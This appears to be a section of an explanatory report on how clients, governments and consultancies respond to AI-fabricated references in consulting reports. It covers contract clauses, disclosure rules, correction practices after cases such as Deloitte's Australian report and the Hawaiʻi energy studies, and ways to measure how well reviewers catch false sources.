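Companies that sell identity and approval software benefit if every action needs a signature. A buyer should ask them how many errors signers catch, since a complete log of approvals doesn't show this. Too many requests could also make approval a formality. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers handled extra work mainly by approving more of it without comment. A firm would probably get more from one careful signature before delivery than from hundreds of signatures on an agent's searches and drafts.

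### What clients now put in their contracts

Australia published suitable contract terms three months after Deloitte won the work, but before Deloitte delivered its report. The Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), which helped to prepare the terms, describes them in *Legal update no. 327* (2025). Consultants who use AI to prepare reports and presentations must get the buyer's approval, check that the AI's output is accurate and keep detailed records of their AI use. Buyers can also ban particular systems. The terms were optional, so they protected only buyers who included them.

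After the Deloitte affair, the government planned stricter rules for its main consulting panels, the lists of approved suppliers from which departments buy advice. *Appendix A* to the Australian Government's AI plan for the public service set a deadline of late 2025 for requiring these suppliers to declare any planned use of AI, and scheduled new clauses in the government's standard contracts for early 2026. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* quotes the principle behind them, that consultants remain fully responsible for their services "regardless of whether generative AI is used in their development or delivery".

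A notice that the Department of Finance released under freedom of information law explains the panel rules. The department asking for quotes either permits AI or forbids it. If it permits AI, bidders must describe which systems they will use, how and to what extent, and how they will handle data. The winning firm may use only the systems the client has approved, and it must check their output and keep detailed records.

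Declaring AI use when bidding would not have been enough in Deloitte's case, because its staff also used chatbots on the footnotes without telling the client. The rule against unapproved systems is more useful because it applies throughout the project. Clients could also ask for a second declaration at delivery, listing the tasks the firm used AI for.

Private clients can demand similar terms. *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), a presentation by the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, revises a clause in which the supplier does not promise error-free work. The new version bans the supplier from using AI without the customer's written consent, extends the ban to subcontractors and makes the supplier responsible for everything it delivers. Another suggested clause requires deliverables to be free of material inaccuracies and "fabricated sources".

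The United States has taken a narrower approach. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of federal purchasing, introduced an AI clause on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. But the clause mainly protects government data when agencies buy language models, and it does not apply if a contractor uses such models only in its internal systems. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an earlier draft that would have given contractors 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system used to perform it.

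Massachusetts has a broader disclosure rule in its terms for information technology contracts. According to the state Comptroller's *Frequently Asked Questions*, contractors must disclose any use of AI in their products or services without being asked.

The table considers how each set of terms would apply to a consultant who uses the firm's own chatbot to complete footnotes.

| Terms | Would they cover the chatbot? | Do they require accuracy checks? |
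|---|---|---|
| Australian model clauses (March 2025) | Yes, if the buyer includes them | Yes |
| Australian consulting panels | Yes | Yes, if the client permits AI |
| GSA clause (October 2026) | Apparently not | Not for this use |
| Massachusetts technology terms | Probably, for contracts that use them | Not in the disclosure rule |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's bidding rules | Only if the bidder planned to use it | Not in the declaration |

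Clients could soon learn little about the risk from disclosure alone, because if almost every firm uses AI for something, almost every bidder will declare it. Records of the checks are more helpful because the client can inspect them and ask to see the sources. In December 2025 Australia also introduced an impact assessment tool, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) says public bodies may use when suppliers provide services with AI. It could help officials decide which contracts justify closer checking.

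### What professional guidance adds

Courts and bar associations already make lawyers answer for the authorities they cite. For businesses in general, Cybersecurity Law & Strategy recommends listing every AI tool in use, including "shadow AI", which staff have adopted without formal approval. It also advises executives to require fact-checking of high-impact output, make named people accountable for AI-assisted work, train staff, and document how they reach decisions.

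Companies are advised to keep records partly as legal self-defence, because records help a company show that it behaved reasonably. But records can also count against the company. If the bus consultancy's list shows that nobody checked the Marsh article, the ministry will have an easier claim. Some firms may therefore prefer to keep no list, so clients have to demand one.

Consultants have fewer professional rules than lawyers or auditors, as the failed complaint about Newfoundland and Labrador's health plan showed. Unless legislators or regulators change this, a consultancy's duty to check its references will come mainly from its contracts and the general law of negligence.

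### Correcting a report after delivery

When somebody finds a false source in a delivered report, the firm should tell the client immediately, even before it knows the cause. The GSA's 72-hour limit would be a reasonable model for consulting contracts. In the notice, the firm can simply identify the error and say it is checking the rest. Deloitte instead began by assuring its Australian client that the findings were unaffected.

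Readers also need an easy way to report errors. Roberts told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that he knew of several criticisms of his energy report, but that only one group had contacted him about a specific mistake. More readers might have reported mistakes to him if the cover had named a contact.

If an error could affect a report's conclusions, withdrawing the report while somebody checks the rest is safer than replacing one sentence, as Roberts learned from his hasty correction. When he withdrew his report, he promised a comprehensive review, comments from interested groups and a revised edition, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa. Academic journals usually leave retracted articles online with a prominent notice, so people who saw them quoted elsewhere can find out what was wrong. Consultancies could do the same instead of deleting the report.

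The new version should come with a list of every change, including deleted claims. Deloitte gave its Australian client such a list for the disputed references, but the public saw it only after the department released its correspondence. The department's notice about the third version did not list the changes, so a reader would have to compare two long documents to find them.

The correction to Hawaiʻi's study of natural gas was more informative. *Alternative Fuels, Repowering and Energy Transition Study Updated* lists the state energy office's revisions. One fixed a misplaced parenthesis that had made a formula use the price of natural gas instead of the price of oil, which understated the savings from switching. That explanation is precise enough for anyone with the spreadsheet to check.

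However, the energy office gave the same early assurances as other organisations in this report. In a letter of 19 March, the Hawaiʻi State Energy Office (2026) wrote that its contractor, HDR, had found no other such errors in the "key alternatives", and that the correction would not materially affect the published conclusions. Yet the office was removing an entire scenario, which Big Island Now reports it had previously endorsed. The list of revisions also includes a formula error in two other alternatives, so HDR's first check may have missed it. One of the outside research groups concluded that the errors made key results "incorrect". After a firm delivers a serious mistake, someone else should decide whether its findings still hold.

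A refund should reflect the harm, and Deloitte's did not. A contract could require the consultancy to pay for an independent check of the whole report and to refund the fee for any section whose evidence fails the check. The client would still need a separate claim for losses from acting on the report.

The published cause should be detailed enough for someone to prevent a repeat. "Human error" and "AI hallucination" are too vague. Roberts's account was more useful because readers could learn which check he had skipped.

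### Is there evidence that these rules work?

The evidence is strongest for looking up every source. Australian officials checked Deloitte's footnotes without any special software and found at least a dozen works they could not trace. Liu and colleagues' test adds evidence that software can find many errors in legal citations, but they inserted most of the errors in the test and warn that the results may not apply to real filings.

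No public study seems to have measured whether contract terms or sign-off records reduce false references in consulting reports. The Australian panel rules are too recent to have much of a track record. Counting scandals before and after the rules would not show whether they work, because outsiders find these errors largely by chance. The number of known cases could rise because more people started looking, or fall because journalists lost interest.

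Firms could measure how well their own checks work, for example by planting ten false references in a draft and counting how many the reviewer finds, as Liu and colleagues did with their excerpts. The firm would have to keep a list of the planted references and remove every one before delivery.

Another method estimates how many false references remain by having two people check the same report independently. Suppose one finds 12 false references and the other finds ten, eight of which the first also found. The second person caught eight of the first person's 12, or two-thirds. If the second person catches two-thirds of all false references and found ten, the report probably contains about 15. Together the two found 14, so perhaps one remains. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low if both people tend to miss the same errors, which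 is likely when a real article subtly fails to support a claim.
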